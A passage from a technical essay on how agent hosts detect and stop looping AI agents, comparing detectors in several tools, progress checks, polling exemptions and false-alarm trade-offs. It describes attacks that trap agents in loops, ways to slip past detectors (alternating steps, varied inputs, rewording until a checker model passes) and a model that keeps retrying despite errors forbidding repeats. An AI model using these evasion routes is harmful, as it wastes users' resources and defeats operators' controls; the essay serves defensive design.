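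open(page A) → open(page B) → open(page A) → open(page B) …

but its documented patterns don't include a circle of three pages.

Other detectors count repeats within a window of recent steps. The coding agent Crush checks whether more than five of the last ten steps are identical, as the tests in *fix: detect and stop tool call infinite loops* show. This catches repetition even when other calls interrupt it, but it misses an agent that strictly alternates between two steps, because each step appears exactly five times in ten.

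OpenRouter keeps a separate count for each tool, and calls to other tools don't reset it, so it catches a loop through any number of tools if each tool gets the same input every time. It misses an agent that alternates between two inputs to a single tool, as in the trace above, because a changed input resets the count. An agent that passes a slightly different draft around the loop each time would escape all three rules.

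### No checked progress

A host can look for progress instead of repetition, where progress means a change in the state of the task that the host can check for itself. It raises an alarm when the agent has made k calls without such a change. For example, an agent that is supposed to issue a refund might read twelve different help pages while the order record stays the same. No call repeats an earlier one, but a limit of k = 10 would catch the agent.

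The assistant ZeptoClaw uses a simple check that treats three unchanged screens in a row as a warning sign. But a changed screen doesn't necessarily mean progress, because a pop-up that closes and reappears changes the screen every time.

Even real changes may be worthless, as when an agent keeps adding an item to a shopping basket and taking it out again:

add(ticket) → remove(ticket) → add(ticket) → remove(ticket)

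To catch this, the host can list the milestones in advance and count each one only once. With M milestones and at most k calls allowed between them, the run can't last longer than

M × k

calls. Ten milestones and a limit of eight calls give a maximum of 80. The host hasn't solved the halting problem here. It has made steady progress a condition for continuing, so every run has to end.

Chen and colleagues combine several of these signals in *Bounded Autonomy*. Their host looks at recent calls, outputs and verified changes, and steps in when identical calls, repeated errors or a lack of progress reach a set threshold. The paper doesn't give the thresholds or measure the detector separately from the budgets, so it isn't clear how much the detector contributed.

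Progress checks are the strongest of these detectors against an attacker, because new wording and new arguments don't count as progress. They are also the hardest to set up, because a program can't verify every kind of work.

### Thresholds and false alarms

| Software | What counts as repetition | What happens | On by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Same call in a row | Note at 3, turn ends at 20 | Yes |
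| OpenHands | Same action and result | Can stop the run at 4, or at 3 if each ends in an error | Yes |
| OpenRouter | Same input to the same tool | Recorded at 2, blocked at 3, run stopped at 6 | No |
| OpenCode | Same call in a row | Can ask the user at 3 | Not stated |
| AG2 | Same call in a row | Warning at 3 | Not stated |

The thresholds differ partly because they trigger different responses. A mistaken warning after three calls does little harm, but ending the turn by mistake can do more, and OpenClaw waits until the 20th call to do that.

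An earlier version of OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection* page describes more elaborate detectors, which checked for alternating calls and for polling without progress. They compared results but ignored details that always change, such as process numbers and running times. They were off by default, and the page advised users who got false alarms to raise the thresholds or turn off the detector responsible. It also said the detectors were rarely necessary with the most capable models. OpenClaw has since replaced them with the simple count, which never compares results.

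The best-documented false alarms come from Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. It counts identical calls and also uses a language model to judge from the recent history whether the agent is stuck. SandyTao520 (2026), in *fix(core): reduce LLM-based loop detection false positives*, explains that this model flagged legitimate batch work, such as adding a header to many files. The model's input included only the recent turns and not the user's request, so it had no evidence that the user had asked for the repetition. Its instructions also didn't include a check for whether the calls concerned different files.

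The fix gave the model the user's request and told it to compare file names and contents. It also reduced the chances for a false alarm by checking less often, moving the first check from turn 30 to turn 40 and lengthening the default interval between checks from three turns to ten. Suppose each check has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm. In a legitimate job of 240 turns, the old schedule would have 71 checks and a 51% chance of at least one false alarm. The new schedule would have 21 checks and a 19% chance. The 1% figure is invented, since the change came with tests of the code but no measured rate of false alarms.

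### Waiting for a job, or for nothing

Polling, or repeatedly checking whether something has finished, is the hardest case for a detector. An agent that starts a software build and checks on it once a minute might get the replies "61% done", "64% done" and "66% done". A malicious status tool can return the same replies when no build is running.

When a genuine wait for a build and a wait caused by an attack produce identical traces, a detector that uses only the trace has to treat them alike. It will either interrupt the genuine wait or allow the attack to continue. A better algorithm wouldn't help, because the trace doesn't contain the information that distinguishes the two cases. The host needs information about the task, such as how long this build normally takes, or access to the build server's records.

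Control experiments by Yu and colleagues show that the number of checks is a poor sign of whether an agent is stuck. The agent reached its cap of 40 turns when changes never stopped, but also when they stopped after 45 seconds, because some of the backlog remained. In the second case, the host cut off a wait that would have ended. To tell the two cases apart, the host would have had to know whether new changes would keep arriving.

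Software makers usually deal with polling by exempting it. OpenRouter's documentation uses a status tool as its example of a tool the detector should never count. OpenClaw skips its own waiting and polling tools, and any plugin tool whose author has marked it as repeatable. The author of a malicious plugin could therefore switch off the guard for that plugin. It would be safer to let the host's operator grant the exemption, and to give exempt tools a higher limit instead of no limit.

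A better approach is to have ordinary code in the host do the waiting instead of the model. The code can check the job every minute without using tokens, and call the model again only when the job finishes or a deadline passes. A tool that falsely reports needing more time can still delay the agent until the deadline, but its reports don't add to the token bill.

### Asking a model to spot the attack

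In *Breaking Agents*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues tested whether an agent's own model could recognise an attack before acting on it. They showed the model the user's request with the planted instruction attached. In one version, they asked it whether the text could be harmful or break the rules of use, and in another, whether the text was meant to make the model malfunction. For comparison, they included openly harmful instructions from an earlier benchmark. The table gives the share of attacks the model flagged.

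| Planted instruction | Asked about harm | Asked about malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| Cause direct harm | 83.7% | 42.7% |
| Steal data | 100% | 69.3% |
| Repeat an action | 0% | 20% |
| Do something irrelevant | 0% | 0% |

Even when asked a question written for these attacks, the model flagged only a fifth of the instructions to repeat an action. When the researchers showed it the planted instruction alone, it flagged none. These results date from 2024, and the models are long out of date. The test also covered only the wording of the request, and a checker that saw the agent repeat an action 50 times would have had much more evidence.

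Some evidence comes from Yu and colleagues, who asked GLM-5.3-flash, a 2026 model, to score requests from 0 (text designed to make an agent loop) to 1 (an ordinary business request). A score of 0.7 was enough to pass, and the model scored each request three times. The original wording of a sentence that kept the agent polling got 0.60, 0.60 and 0.90, and a paraphrase got 0.40, 0.70 and 0.75. By the median, the original failed and the paraphrase passed, though both led the agent to make 40 calls.

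The model did score the same task higher without the added sentence, with a median of 0.95. A pass mark of 0.8 would have rejected both attacks and accepted the harmless requests. But this was a single task, and scores for the same text varied by up to 0.35. An attacker could also keep rewording the sentence until it passed.

A checking model uses resources of its own, and an attacker can try to slow it down or mislead it like any other model. An automated reviewer of the Gemini CLI change warned that giving the checker the user's raw request could expose it to prompt injection, and the developers then put the request inside tags. Tags show the model where the request begins and ends, but they don't guarantee that it will ignore instructions inside them.

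### Warn, restart, ask or stop

False alarms matter more when stuck agents are rare. Suppose one run in a thousand gets stuck, and a detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In 100,000 runs, it flags 95 stuck agents and 999 healthy ones. A host that stopped every flagged run would lose about ten healthy runs for each stuck one it stopped. If it began with a warning instead, most of the healthy agents it flagged could carry on.

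Warnings use few resources, but the model may ignore them. In the forum post *Gemini 2.5 Pro - Tool Call Looping Bug*, a user describes a model that kept making the same call even after the tool returned an error forbidding repeats. OpenRouter warns that if a system blocks a call but never stops the run, the model can retry the blocked call indefinitely. *Module loop_guard*, the documentation for another agent's detector, describes a sensible compromise in which the host gives feedback the first time it detects a loop and stops the run the second time.

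OpenRouter can also hand the next turn to a stronger model. This may help an agent that is stuck on a hard problem, but an attacker who triggers the detector could make the victim pay for the more expensive model. Developers can limit how often OpenRouter switches to the stronger model in a conversation.

Restarting from a saved state can remove the text that caused the agent to get stuck. In *Bounded Autonomy*, the host builds a new context from facts it has verified and leaves out any results it has isolated. It also checks which actions have already taken effect. If a payment went through, the agent doesn't repeat it, and if the host can't find out, it doesn't let the agent retry blindly. Without this check, an agent restarted partway through a booking could book twice. Restarts also need a limit, such as the shared recovery pool.

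A person can often tell at a glance whether repetition makes sense. But an agent that runs overnight may wait until morning for an answer, and an attacker can wear out the reviewer with repeated alarms. Some users approve every request automatically, and if each approval resets the count, the detector no longer limits anything. The host should therefore keep a total that approvals don't reset.

Only stopping the run reliably ends the spending, but it leaves the task unfinished, as running out of budget does. When OpenRouter stops a run, it closes any unfinished tool calls with an error so that the user can resume the conversation later. It also keeps the counts, so they don't reset if the agent immediately repeats the same call.
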